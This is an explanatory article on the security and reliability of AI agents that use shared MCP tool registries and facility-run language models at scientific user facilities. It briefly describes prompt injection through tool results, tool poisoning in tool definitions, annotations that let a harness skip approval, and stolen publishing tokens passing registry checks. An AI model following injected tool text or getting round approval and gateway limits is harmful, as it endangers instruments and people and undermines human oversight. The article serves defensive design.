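# Shared tool registries and facility-run language models for AI agents: security and reliability

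## How an agent gets its tools and its model

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act on its output. The model only reads input and writes text. To search a database, submit a computing job or move a sample under an X-ray beam, it needs tools, which are functions that another program runs. That program, the agent harness, gives the model a list of available tools, runs the ones the model calls and returns the results. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses, and so is the software that some laboratories have written to operate their instruments.

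An agent's tools and model often come from different people, and the person using the agent may have supplied neither. A tool server is a program that offers one or more tools, and its author may be a colleague, a company or a stranger. A tool registry is a shared catalogue where agents or their developers find tools or tool servers. The model usually runs on an inference service, which answers requests from many users over a network.

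Facilities (institutions that run shared scientific instruments or computers for outside users) have begun to use such agents. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on deployments at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray source at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Agents there help run beamlines (the experimental stations that receive the X-rays), search logbooks and analyse data.

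### From request to result

Suppose a visiting scientist asks an agent to image a small region of a mounted sample. Harnesses and tool servers commonly communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for discovering and calling tools, whose maintainers publish under the protocol's name. An MCP tool definition has a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. It may also have a display title, icons, a schema for the output and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour. Du and colleagues use the name aps2idd.acquire_image to show how a tool at beamline 2-ID-D should identify itself. Here is an imaginary definition to go with it:

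```json
{
  "name": "aps2idd.acquire_image",
  "description": "Scan a square region of the mounted sample and return an X-ray fluorescence image. Align the sample first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "x_um": { "type": "number", "description": "Horizontal centre, in micrometres" },
      "y_um": { "type": "number", "description": "Vertical centre, in micrometres" },
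      "width_um": { "type": "number", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500 },
      "step_um": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.2 }
    },
    "required": ["x_um", "y_um", "width_um", "step_um"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": false, "openWorldHint": false }
}
```

The harness first sends the tool server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tool definitions and states how long the harness may reuse them. The example in *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs tools, allows five minutes.

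Next the harness sends the definitions and the scientist's message to the inference service in the same request. It may have to rename the tool first. MCP allows dots in names, but Anthropic's *Define tools* allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, so a harness that uses Anthropic's Claude models would send something like `aps2idd_acquire_image`. Codex CLI prefixes the tool's name with the server's name, which also distinguishes tools named `search` on different servers. Anthropic's service then adds the definitions to the system prompt, the text that the model reads before the conversation.

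If the model selects the tool, it returns a structured call containing the tool's name and a set of arguments, such as a region 20 micrometres wide centred at (120, 45) with a step of 0.5. The model does not run the tool itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it receives the schema and later the result, but never the tool's code.

The harness forwards the call to the tool server as a `tools/call` request. The server checks the arguments, runs the scan and returns the result. If the model had asked for a step of 0.1, the server should have returned an error message that the model could act on, perhaps by trying again with a larger step. Du and colleagues want tools to work at this level, so that the agent supplies positions and step sizes while ordinary code moves the motors, operates the shutter and collects the detector data.

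Results from an instrument can be harder to return to the model. Many model interfaces accept only text as a tool result, so when an instrument produces an image, the harness has to take it out of the server's reply and insert it as a separate message. A scan can also take minutes or hours, and some interfaces reject a conversation in which a tool call has no reply. Du and colleagues suggest that the harness return an interim result with a job number and deliver the image when the scan finishes.

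Finally, the harness adds the call and its result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another call. In Codex CLI, each request contains the whole conversation so far, including the tool definitions and every earlier result, as Bolin describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). Whoever operates the inference service therefore receives all of it. The repetition is practical because the service can reuse its earlier computation when the beginning of the prompt is unchanged. Changing the tool list mid-conversation prevents this reuse, which gives harness developers a reason to keep using an older list.

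The loop also puts text written by other people, such as a logbook entry, web page or file header returned by a tool, in the same context as the scientist's request. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. It can arrive in a tool result or in a tool definition, and the second case is called tool poisoning.

### What the model reads, what code enforces and what a person sees

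The model chooses among tools by their names, descriptions and schemas. In the beamline example, the limit on the step size and the instruction to align the sample first look much alike to the model, but only the limit is written as a rule that a program can check. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all inputs, and Anthropic also offers a strict mode that makes the model's arguments conform to the schema. If the model overlooks the instruction to align the sample, nothing in the tool's definition stops the scan.

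For that reason, Du and colleagues treat an agent as a fallible operator and do not rely on it for physical safety. They want travel ranges, exposure limits and shutter interlocks enforced in firmware or the instrument's control software wherever possible, and otherwise in the tool's own code. They also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system that is read-only by default and allows writing only to the channels a task needs. The gateway's restrictions apply whichever harness or tool server is running. The harness may offer less protection than its users assume. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex CLI covers the built-in shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers must supply their own guardrails.

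When a human approves a tool call, they usually see the call but not the tool's definition. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) surveyed the popular harnesses Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. All four display the tool's name, arguments and result for each call, though some of that may be in a collapsed panel. From this display, the scientist could check that the region is right, but could not see the description that led the model to pick this tool or fill in an argument a certain way.

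Agents often call tools without asking anyone for approval. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but does not require it. The four harnesses in the 2025 survey asked for confirmation by default. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined a broader group of 41 open-source products and found that 7 prompt before an ordinary MCP call, while 32 have no approval step in a default setup. Those 32 include all 16 developer kits, where one might expect the developer to add a prompt later. The omission is harder to excuse in the other 16, which are among the group's 25 finished applications.

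Annotations can also determine whether a harness asks for approval. Codex CLI skips its prompt if the annotations describe a tool as non-destructive and confined to its own system. The imaginary definition above does this, so Codex CLI would start the scan without asking. Whoever writes the tool server also writes the annotations, and under the MCP specification, harness developers are to treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server.

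### From plugins to a common protocol

Tool calling became a standard part of commercial models in 2023. Researchers showed that year that a language model could learn to use tools largely from examples it generated itself, and others soon trained models on more than 16,000 real programming interfaces. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services by reading a description that each service published. Function calling followed in June, letting developers send tool definitions with a request and get back a function name and arguments in a fixed format. Ding and Stevens (2026) point out in *ToolRegistry* that this is the old pattern of the remote procedure call, in which one program has another run a named function. Function calling is new in that a language model picks the function.

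Other model developers adopted function calling with slightly different formats, so a tool written for one harness and model often needed new code for the next. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that tools would not be tied to a particular harness or model. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) marked its first anniversary. By mid-2026, its main software kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month, though many were automatic and the figure doesn't measure the number of people or working agents using them. A tool server written once can now work with many harnesses, and a harness can use tools written by people its developers have never met.

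The current version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), its main change is that every request now stands alone, so the server does not have to remember a session, and harnesses can store tool lists for a stated time. No newer version had appeared by early December. The maintainers had aimed for one that month, but *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) set the next release for 30 March 2027. According to the roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026), work under way for the coming versions includes a way for harnesses to learn about tools as needed, instead of loading a server's full list at the start. Older versions will be around for some time. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes that the specification provides for servers that support both old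 and new versions and sets no date for retiring the old ones.

### Four things that can change separately

Once strangers' tools became easy to connect, people needed somewhere to find them. The official MCP Registry, still in preview, is a catalogue of publicly available tool servers. It holds no software. As Model Context Protocol describes it, an entry gives a server's name, where to find it and how to start it. The registry checks that a publisher controls the account or internet domain in the server's name. It leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the code and to the marketplaces that build on its listings. It also excludes private servers, so a facility whose beamline tools sit on an internal network would have to run a registry of its own. (The word has a second use: the ToolRegistry of Ding and Stevens is a software library inside a harness, not a public catalogue.)

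Four things come between a registry entry and the scan that runs, and each can change while the others stay the same.

| What can change | Where it is | A change to the beamline tool |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | In the catalogue | A new version of the entry gives a different web address |
| Software package | On a package registry such as npm or PyPI | The maintainer releases version 1.3 of the tool server |
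| Live tool definition | In the server's reply to `tools/list` | The description gains a sentence |
| Tool behaviour | In the running code and whatever it depends on | The same call exposes the sample for twice as long |

Publishers cannot edit a published version of a registry entry, but they can publish a new one. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the whole official registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changes to their listed description, packages or web addresses. Most of these changes may well be routine maintenance. The entry's version number is also separate from the package's. Under the Model Context Protocol, publishers are advised but not required to keep the two aligned.

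A remote server runs on its operator's own machines, so the user may have no package to inspect. Its registry entry gives only a web address, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Remote servers*, the registry does not check that the publisher controls that address. The operator can replace the software there without changing the entry.

The model reads the live tool definition, which the official registry does not record. Kraishan found no tool definitions in the registry's 72,606 version records, because the format has no place for them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The specification also allows a server to return different tools to callers with different permissions, so a reviewer with an administrator's account and a visiting scientist may get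 different lists from the same server on the same day.

Behaviour is the hardest of the four to observe, since the code can change while the definition stays identical. *ProbeID* (2026) tested for such changes by sending the same calls to tools at different times and comparing the replies. After 24 hours, 4 of 59 tools had changed by more than their normal variation, but three of those belonged to a weather server, whose replies are expected to change. When the researchers had to reinstall four servers, they used the exact versions they had recorded, yet three more tools behaved differently afterwards. The sample is small, but it shows that reinstalling the same version does not always restore the same behaviour.

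### The model at the other end

The harness also needs a model to send requests to, and the choice of model is often a setting. Codex CLI, for instance, works with any inference service that supports the right request format. The model can be a company's, which the company or a cloud provider runs, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. According to Ding and Stevens, common programs for running open-weight models had little or no MCP support as of May 2026. These programs can still be used with MCP tools, because the harness can communicate with the tool servers and pass the model ordinary function definitions.

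A facility's network may limit which models an agent can use. Computers that control instruments typically sit on an isolated private network, and Du and colleagues advise choosing an inference service that those computers can reach. Their two options are models that the institution provides, such as Argonne's Argo service, and models that a team hosts locally. They also suggest a local model as a fallback when the main service is down, provided that the harness shows the user the switch or asks for approval.

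Switching an agent's model deserves attention because two models given the same tool definition can call the tool differently. Anthropic reports that Claude is more reliable with certain tool definitions it was trained on than with custom equivalents. A beamline tool that works well with one model therefore needs retesting with the next.

A facility that wants agents to use its instruments must decide who vets the shared tools: the facility itself, the operators of public catalogues, or each user who connects a server. It must also decide who runs the model that reads the tool definitions and receives the results. In January 2026, a workshop of scientific user facilities proposed that facilities do both, by keeping shared registries of their tools and running language models on their own computers.

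## The case for tools and models run by the facility

The workshop met at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California on 21 and 22 January 2026. Its 100 participants came from eight US Department of Energy (DOE) facilities and two allied ones, and their work ranged from particle accelerators and beamlines to genomics and supercomputing. They wrote up their conclusions together on the last afternoon, and Hellert, Abramov and colleagues (2026) published them on 21 April as *Agentic AI for User Facilities*. About 60 of the registered participants worked at Berkeley Lab itself, so the paper's consensus leans towards that laboratory's experience.

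### What the workshop proposed

One of the report's six priorities for the next 6 to 18 months combines shared MCP registries, sandboxes for testing tools, versioned tool definitions and language models served by the facilities. That would fill two gaps in the official MCP Registry, which omits private servers and tool definitions. Hellert and colleagues do not explain what a versioned definition is. Presumably the registry would give each release of a tool's name, description and schema its own version number, so that a beamline could keep using the version it had tested.

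The report leaves the development of frontier models and general-purpose agent frameworks to industry, and it favours bringing commercial inference into the laboratories' own services where security permits. The American Science Cloud, a DOE project to connect its laboratories' data and computers, already works this way. *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) lists a gateway to commercial models and to open models running on DOE supercomputers. A "facility-managed" service can therefore pass requests to a company's model, while the facility decides who may use it and for what.

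The notes of one discussion group, *Tools, Interfaces, and Integration Surfaces*, record a need for a tool registry, but some participants doubted that MCP was the right basis for sharing tools and asked whether it was "overkill". The alternative mentioned in the notes is to give agents a machine-readable description of an ordinary web interface and written instructions for using it.

### Why facilities want to share tools

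Much of the motivation comes from duplicated work. According to the same notes, users of the Advanced Light Source, Berkeley Lab's X-ray facility, write many MCP servers for specific jobs. One participant complained that coding agents often rebuild what existing software already does well.

Dozens of beamlines at the Advanced Photon Source describe their instruments using the same software template, so a single tool server, BAIT MCP, can list the devices, read their values and run scans at any of these beamlines. Du and colleagues argue that, as a result, the work of connecting agents to the beamlines only has to be done once.

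The same reasoning applies to security review. A reviewer can check once that, during a scan, BAIT MCP lets an agent read a motor's position but any attempt to move the motor is refused. If there is a mistake, one correction can fix it for every beamline. Dozens of separately written servers would each need a reviewer who understood both agents and the instrument, and a small beamline team may not have one.

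A shared review still depends on how each site uses the tool. BAIT MCP moves hardware as soon as an agent calls the relevant tool, because its developers left human approval to the harness. This makes it much riskier with the many harnesses that don't require approval by default. A useful review would have to state which harnesses and settings it covers.

Sharing should also make tools easier to maintain. Some facilities lose 20% of their staff each year, and Hellert and colleagues want systems that keep running after their first champions leave, with clear documentation and deployments that others can reproduce. Dylan McReynolds, who leads the data platforms programme at the Advanced Light Source, told Lee that common, centralised tools would be easier to share and maintain. The team at the Advanced Photon Source has repeatedly changed models and harnesses without touching its instrument-control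 code. This supports part of the argument because it shows the value of keeping tools separate from harnesses, but a facility can do that without a shared registry.

### Whose authority an agent uses

The workshop proposed treating an agent as acting for a particular user, with some or all of that user's rights and no others. For example, a visiting scientist's agent could operate the beamline only during the scientist's allotted time and could not use a neighbouring instrument. The facility's existing login and permission systems would enforce these limits.

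Within those rights, agents would have read-only access by default, and a person would approve any consequential change. The facility would log what each agent read, changed and ran, so that staff could trace a failure or check a result. The facility could apply these rules without a shared registry, but a registry could help it apply them consistently by excluding tools that do not support them.

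Osprey, an agent platform developed at Berkeley Lab for accelerator control rooms, shows how the rules can work together. Hellert, Martino and colleagues describe a series of checks between the model and the accelerator in *Status of Osprey*. Software first screens the agent's code for risky patterns. An operator then approves, changes or rejects the proposed action. If the operator approves it, the system checks that it uses only permitted control channels and stays within their limits, then runs it in a container with restricted network access.

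Applying such rules across several sites is harder. The workshop report identifies authentication and authorisation as the critical barrier, particularly for long jobs that pass between facilities. DOE's 17 national laboratories and 28 user facilities require dozens of different login systems, according to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026). The American Science Cloud is meant to provide a common identity system, but in May 2026 only DOE laboratories had access to the cloud. That left out the university and industry scientists who make up much of a user facility's clientele.

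### The demonstration across sites

To test the idea, the workshop proposed a demonstration within 12 to 18 months. The same agent workflow would run at several facilities, using each facility's own tools from a shared registry. Counting from the workshop, the demonstration would be due between January and July 2027. No report of it had turned up by early December 2026, although several projects had done parts of it.

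Osprey comes closest. By May 2026, seven DOE accelerator facilities were using the same code, each with its own configuration, and Berkeley Lab's *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team* later put the number at eight. At the Advanced Light Source, an agent wrote and ran a complete measurement of a magnetic device from a single request, with an operator's approval. Preparing the measurement took roughly a hundredth of the effort an expert would have needed to write the script by hand. Osprey's use at several sites is good evidence that an agent platform can move between facilities. However, the Osprey paper does not mention a shared tool registry, and each site's configuration can include its own tool servers.

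Supercomputing offers examples too. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) presented Trinity, a platform whose central agent turns a user's requests into MCP calls to three Department of Energy (DOE) computing centres. *ModCon Confab26* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that more than 180 people attended a DOE hackathon in April, with six live demonstrations on systems at several sites, including one of an agent working through Argonne's computing interface. *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department is already deploying agents across its laboratories and wants a broader network.

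The demonstration's stated aim is to show that tools and workflows can move between sites. To learn whether a shared registry also makes them safer, the organisers would have to submit some bad tools and see which ones the reviewers caught.

### The hub planned for the Advanced Photon Source

The most detailed plan for a facility registry is the MCP/Skills Hub that Du and colleagues proposed in September 2026. It would hold tools and skills. Skills are written procedures, sometimes with scripts, that a harness gives the model when a task needs them. For instance, a tool might acquire an image, while a skill might describe how to focus the beam using several tools.

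The hub would cover four kinds of capability:

- searching logbooks, publications, technical reports and experiment records
- controlling instruments and the accelerator
- analysing data during and after an experiment
- using supercomputers for demanding calculations.

The hub "does not yet exist", but the facility already has some of what it would contain. A service searches the facility's logbooks and technical documents, and agents send image analysis to an Argonne supercomputer. The accelerator staff have also started a marketplace of shared skills. In one case, an agent searched two years of records to find which beam position monitors failed most often. After an expert checked the procedure, the team packaged it as a skill that others could run on request.

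Particle physicists have a similar marketplace. Slides from the *USATLAS Face-to-Face · Throughput Computing Week 2026* (2026) raise the question of whether knowledge about a particular computing facility belongs in the shared marketplace or with the facility. It is currently kept in both places, so the two copies could become inconsistent.

The hub's code and documentation would be on GitHub, with a separate repository for each tool or skill. A catalogue website inside Argonne's network would link to these repositories. People could browse the catalogue, and agents could use it to find, download, install and deploy tools. Because agents could install tools themselves, the catalogue's review becomes more important. If a harness lets an agent install tools without asking, the administrator who approved the catalogue entry may be the last person to look at the tool before it runs.

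### One tool from submission to withdrawal

The imaginary `aps2idd.acquire_image` tool from the previous section shows which questions the plan answers and which it leaves open. Two other sources help with the open ones. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype registry for whole agents, and many of its mechanisms would also work for tools. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP01 Implement tool registry and catalog management* offers guidance for companies, though it also recommends Amazon's own product.

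To submit a tool, a beamline scientist puts the tool server's code and documentation in a repository and asks for a catalogue entry. Du and colleagues specify that update requests must go through Argonne's single sign-on system, so the facility knows who made them. A first submission would presumably work the same way. They do not say who may submit a tool or what its documentation must contain. AWS recommends rejecting any tool that lacks a statement of purpose, input schemas, error codes, rate limits or authentication requirements. AgentHub would have software check a standard description of each agent, including the permissions it needs.

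An administrator audits the submission and decides whether to approve it. The plan does not specify whether the administrator reads the code, the tool definition or both, or which faults should lead to rejection. It requires an extra level of review for skills that move motors or otherwise change an instrument's state, but does not set the same rule for tools, even though the tool `acquire_image` moves motors. The hub plan also lacks the test sandbox that the workshop requested.

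A review can serve many sites only if the other sites know what the reviewer did. Pautsch and colleagues propose attaching an evidence record to each version, listing the test method, inputs, software environment and results. Another facility could then repeat the test instead of relying on an approval mark.

**Release.** Once the administrator approves the tool, its catalogue entry points to a specific commit (a saved state of the code) or to a release tag. A commit gives stronger protection because its identifier depends on its contents, whereas a repository's owner can usually move a tag to different code. The beamline staff or an agent then installs the server. The plan does not require anyone to check that the running server matches the approved code, or that it sends the model the definition the administrator reviewed.

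If the maintainer adds a sentence to the tool's description, the catalogue keeps pointing to the old version until someone makes an authenticated request and an administrator approves the new one. Du and colleagues call this step promotion. Microsoft's *Plugin Marketplace* describes a similar rule for its plugins, which stay at the commit the customer installed unless the customer turns on automatic updates.

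The hub plan does not specify whether copies already running at beamlines would update automatically or whether each beamline would decide for itself. AWS recommends keeping several versions active during a transition, which would let a beamline finish an experiment before changing its tools. But it would also keep older versions in use, with any faults the update was meant to fix.

**Withdrawal.** If the new version causes problems, staff need to return to the previous one. Du and colleagues call for a way to roll back but do not describe how it would work, who could order it or how quickly it would reach every beamline. AgentHub keeps a permanent log that can list a version as active, deprecated, retired or revoked, with a reason for each change. Its search and installation functions would no longer offer a revoked version, but a server already running on a beamline computer would continue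 until someone stopped it or the harness checked the log.

Withdrawing a tool abruptly can also cause trouble. Pautsch and colleagues recall the left-pad incident, in which the removal of a trivial package from the npm software registry disrupted thousands of projects. AWS advises notifying a tool's users before retiring it. That works for an obsolete tool, but a malicious one has to be removed quickly, so a facility registry would need a procedure for each case.

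### What central review would have to achieve

A shared registry could prevent many local mistakes, but a mistake in the registry could reach every site. Suppose ten facilities consider a tool with a hidden fault, and each facility's own reviewer has a 30% chance of missing it. On average, three facilities would adopt the tool. If a better-equipped central team reviewed it for all ten and had only a 10% chance of missing the fault, the average would fall to one. But there would be a 10% chance that all ten facilities adopt the tool and a 90% chance that none do. With separate reviews, the chance of all ten adopting it would be about six in a million if the reviewers' mistakes were independent.

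These numbers are only an illustration, but the comparison can be put more generally. Let *q* be the chance that a faulty tool gets past a local review and *Q* the chance that it gets past the central one. Let *r* be the additional chance that a harmful version reaches the registry without a proper review, perhaps because someone has stolen an administrator's password. Central review reduces the average number of affected facilities if

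*Q* + *r* < *q*.

A shared registry has to be more reliable if a simultaneous failure at every facility is worse than the same number of failures at different times. It probably is worse for scientific facilities, since researchers could not move their work to another site while the first one recovered. Hellert and colleagues also warn that one prominent failure can destroy trust in agents, and a shared registry could spread that loss of trust to every participating facility.

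The facilities' best reply is that *q* may be very high. A beamline scientist who writes a tool server for personal use may have no one to review it, in which case even a modest central review would be an improvement. Separate reviewers may also make the same mistakes, especially if they use the same scanning software, so ten reviews can be much less effective than calculated.

However, a central registry gives attackers a valuable target. Pautsch and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of maintainer accounts control most npm packages. A facility registry with a few administrators would concentrate control further, although single sign-on and a private network should make their accounts harder to attack.

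Facilities could limit the damage from a central mistake by trying each approved version at one beamline before installing it at the others. They could also keep a short local check, mainly of the settings that differ between sites. Both measures give up some of the savings from sharing, but they would stop a mistake from reaching every instrument on the same day.

None of these proposals measures *Q* or *r*. AgentHub's first evaluation tested only whether its search could find the right agent, using eight agents and 24 requests. The best text search ranked the intended agent first 83% of the time. When the researchers added interviews with the candidate agents, the figure fell to 74% and the average search took 101 seconds instead of about half a second. They plan to test the registry's security by submitting malicious entries and measuring how many get through and how long it takes to contain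 them. A facility could run the same test on its own reviewers and compare the results with what its beamlines catch now.

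## The case for open directories and the case for run-time limits

A facility registry depends on one team to decide which tools are fit to use. The designers of the official MCP Registry did not want anyone to make that decision for the whole public, so their registry records who published a tool server and where to find it, and leaves others to judge whether it is safe. A rival view, focused on protecting the instrument, is that no listing, open or curated, deserves much trust, so facilities should prevent harm at run time.

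### How a publisher proves ownership

The official MCP registry began in February 2025, when MCP's creators asked the developers of PulseMCP, a directory of tool servers, and Goose, an agent harness, to help build a common catalogue. It opened that September. Many separate directories already existed. In InfoQ's *Introducing MCP Registry* (2025), Toby Padilla, GitHub's head of MCP, says he wants one source that many later registries could draw on.

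Each server's name has two parts, as in `edu.example/xray-convert`. The part before the slash is the namespace, which corresponds to a GitHub account or to an internet domain written backwards. Suppose a university group that controls the domain example.edu has written a tool server for converting X-ray data files. To list it, the group would take four steps:

1. Write the server's name into the software package. In an npm package the name goes in the `package.json` file, in a PyPI package it goes in the README (a hidden comment is enough), and in a container image it goes in a label.
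2. Upload the package to a public package registry.
3. Prove control of the namespace. The group creates a pair of cryptographic keys and puts the public key in its domain's DNS records or in a file at a fixed address on its website. It signs a timestamp with the private key, and the MCP Registry checks the signature against the public key. A publisher using a GitHub name logs in to GitHub instead.
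4. Submit the registry entry. The MCP Registry checks that the package carries the same name as the entry and then publishes it.

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* describes the check on the package, which stops a stranger from listing the group's package under the stranger's own name. The stranger could still copy the code, add something harmful and publish the result as a new package with a similar name. Both ownership checks would succeed because the stranger owns the copy.

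Remote servers have no package that could contain the server's name, so only the namespace check applies to them. Several publishers can list the same web address under different names, and Model Context Protocol warns catalogue operators not to treat a shared address as a sign that one publisher endorses another. It suggests that publishers who run a server on their own domain also use that domain in the server's name, so that users can see that the two match. A facility could make this a rule and admit only remote servers whose address is within the domain that the publisher has proved it controls.

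The proof is also only as safe as the publisher's credentials. Model Context Protocol now lets only the owners of a GitHub organisation publish under its name, which ordinary members could once do too. Automated releases use a token, which Model Context Protocol's *GitHub Actions* advises publishers to guard closely because anyone holding it can publish or overwrite any server under the organisation's name. A thief with a laboratory's token could put the laboratory's real server name in a harmful package and pass both checks.

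### What the maintainers remove

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol registry remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work. They keep buggy servers, duplicates and even servers with security vulnerabilities. In their moderation policy, they tell users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" and acknowledge that the registry may contain entries that break its rules.

Anyone who finds a malicious server should report it to the package registry that hosts the code and then open an issue on the MCP Registry's GitHub page. If the maintainers agree, they change the entry's status to "deleted". The rest of the entry normally stays readable, so other catalogues can detect the change and remove the server. Publishers can appeal, but they cannot delete their own entries. Copies that people have already installed continue to run regardless.

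Two rules in Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) matter to a scientific facility. The first prohibits tool developers from using the registry for any activity where the registry's failure could lead to death, injury or environmental damage. A facility that controls radiation or high-voltage equipment would need to keep the registry separate from those systems. The second forbids malicious submissions even for research, so AgentHub's planned security test would break the official registry's terms. A facility would have to run such a test on its own copy of the registry.

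### How a private registry builds on the public one

The official registry is meant to supply downstream registries, such as a company's marketplace. Model Context Protocol advises harness developers to connect to one of these instead of reading the official registry directly.

A facility could build its own registry by first copying the official entries through a public interface that requires no login. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests checking for updates about once an hour, and the interface can limit results to entries that have changed since a given time. The facility would discard the servers it does not want, review the rest and add its private ones. It could then publish its registry through the same interface as the official one, so any harness that can read the official registry could read the facility's too.

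The entry format has space for a downstream registry's own information. Here is an imaginary entry for the beamline tools, with the facility's additions under `_meta`:

```json
{
  "server": {
    "name": "org.example-lab/beamline-tools",
    "description": "Imaging tools for beamline 2-ID-D",
    "version": "1.3.0",
    "remotes": [
      { "type": "streamable-http", "url": "https://tools.example-lab.org/mcp" }
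    ]
  },
  "_meta": {
    "org.example-lab.registry/review": {
      "reviewed_on": "2026-11-12",
      "reviewed_by": "controls group",
      "vulnerabilities_found": 0,
      "definitions_sha256": "(hash of the reviewed tool definitions)"
    }
  }
}
```

The hash is a short fingerprint of the tool definitions the reviewer read. It would partly make up for the official format's lack of definitions, but only if the facility's harness checked the live server's definitions against it.

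The facility also has to decide how to handle changes to public servers. If its registry accepts every new version automatically, an attacker with a stolen publishing token could get a harmful version listed within the hour. Holding new versions for review reduces this risk but also delays security fixes. The decision is simpler when the maintainers mark a server as deleted, because the facility loses little by acting at once.

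A facility would have to write or buy the software. The official registry's code is open source, but its maintainers did not design it for others to run and offer no support to those who try. The registry is also unfinished. At the end of November 2026, more than a year after it opened, its documentation still described it as a preview and warned that the maintainers might reset its data. In April, the working group's charter from Model Context Protocol (2026) gave no date for general release of a stable interface. A facility should therefore keep its own copy of any entry it relies on. *MCP Registry Design Principles* from Model Context Protocol allows for outages of up to 24 hours because downstream catalogues will have stored the data.

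### Why keep the directory open

The number of submissions is the most practical reason. The 72,606 version records that Kraishan counted arrived in about eleven months, at more than 200 a day. If each took an hour to review, the registry would need over 25 people working full days, seven days a week. Scanning software could handle much of this, but people would still have to settle doubtful cases and appeals. The design principles rule out features that need constant human moderation, which a small group of maintainers could hardly promise.

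The maintainers also have commercial interests, since Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft all back the registry and sell products that use agents. If they ranked tool servers or rejected those they thought poor, competitors would have reason to suspect the results. The design principles forbid preferential treatment and leave every judgement of quality to downstream catalogues, so a publisher that one catalogue rejects can still appear in another.

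Different users also need different standards. A student trying a tool on a spare laptop may accept a vulnerability that beamline staff could not. A single central threshold would be too strict for the student or too lax for the beamline, whereas operators of separate catalogues can each set their own. Separate catalogues also make it less likely that one mistake will reach every site, provided they do not all rely on the same scanner.

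An open directory is also attractive to a facility because it is easy to leave. If a laboratory stopped maintaining its registry, its users would still have the public names and entries, in a format that other registries can read.

### Who does the vetting?

The main objection to an open directory is that it leaves vetting to others, who may each pass it on in turn. Downstream catalogues can add security checks but are not required to. Under the terms of service, users are urged to evaluate every server before using it, but it is unclear how many do.

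These checks are weakest for remote servers. A remote server has no package on npm or PyPI, so package registries have no code to scan, and a downstream catalogue can examine only the server's replies. If the catalogue does not examine them, the user is the first person who could notice a problem. The user's harness may not help much, since many harnesses call tools without asking the user.

Some catalogues select their entries. Tessl (2025) describes GitHub's MCP registry as entirely curated, with each listing tied to a public code repository. Developers can check a repository's stars, forks and recent changes before choosing a server. These are signs that a project is popular and active, but a popular server can still have a bad tool definition, and its users may each assume that someone else has read it.

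The objection applies less to a facility than to an individual, because a facility has staff who can review tools, and it can configure its harnesses to use only its own registry. Its reviewers can then find candidates in the open directory, so the workshop's proposal and the official registry's design work well together. It is uncertain whether the facility will pay for the reviews year after year.

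### Stopping harm at the instrument

One argument for run-time limits is that they still apply if a tool's author changes it after review, whereas the review covers only the earlier version. They also apply when the tool is sound but the model makes a mistake, or when a logbook entry contains a prompt injection.

Run-time limits also cover code that no registry will list. At the Advanced Photon Source's hard X-ray nanoprobe, one of the agent's tools runs Python code that the agent supplies. A reviewer can approve that tool without knowing what programs it will later run. The number of tools also keeps growing, while the number of instruments at a facility is fairly stable, so protecting each instrument once may take less work than checking every tool.

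Du and colleagues give the most complete account of how to do this at a facility. They are planning a registry themselves, but they insist that a catalogue cannot replace controls on the running system. They mostly recommend practices without measuring how much harm those practices prevent.

Limits in the instrument's firmware or control software are the first line of protection. Besides travel and exposure, they should cover motor speed, acceleration and the rate of commands. They should also block dangerous combinations of settings, such as an open shutter while a detector is in the wrong position. Requests outside the limits should fail before they reach the hardware, and an operator must be able to override the agent at any time.

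The read-only gateway comes next. The Advanced Photon Source uses EPICS, a control system in which each reading or setting, such as a motor's position, has its own named channel. The gateway shows the agent only the channels on a list. For the imaginary `aps2idd.acquire_image` tool, the list might allow writing to the sample stage and the scan controls, allow only reading of the beam current, and leave out the neighbouring beamline.

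Du and colleagues consider the gateway the most robust place to separate reading from writing. An agent cannot loosen its restrictions by changing its own code or running a script that opens a new connection. The gateway can also record the agent's traffic and slow it down without affecting human operators. All of this assumes the agent's computer has no other route to the control system, which the facility has to ensure through its network settings.

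### Limits on the computer and a lock on the instrument

A program normally runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. Pi, an open-source harness that Du and colleagues consider as a base for facility agents, gives third-party extensions the user's full system permissions. A harmful file converter with those permissions could read the user's passwords or another group's unpublished data.

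Run-time isolation limits what the program can reach. Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, starts a program with only selected parts of the file system visible. The converter could read but not alter the experiment's raw data, and could write only to a scratch folder and an output folder. It would run under a dedicated unprivileged account, with caps on memory and computing time. It could connect only to approved inference, tool and data services, which would make it harder to send stolen data elsewhere.

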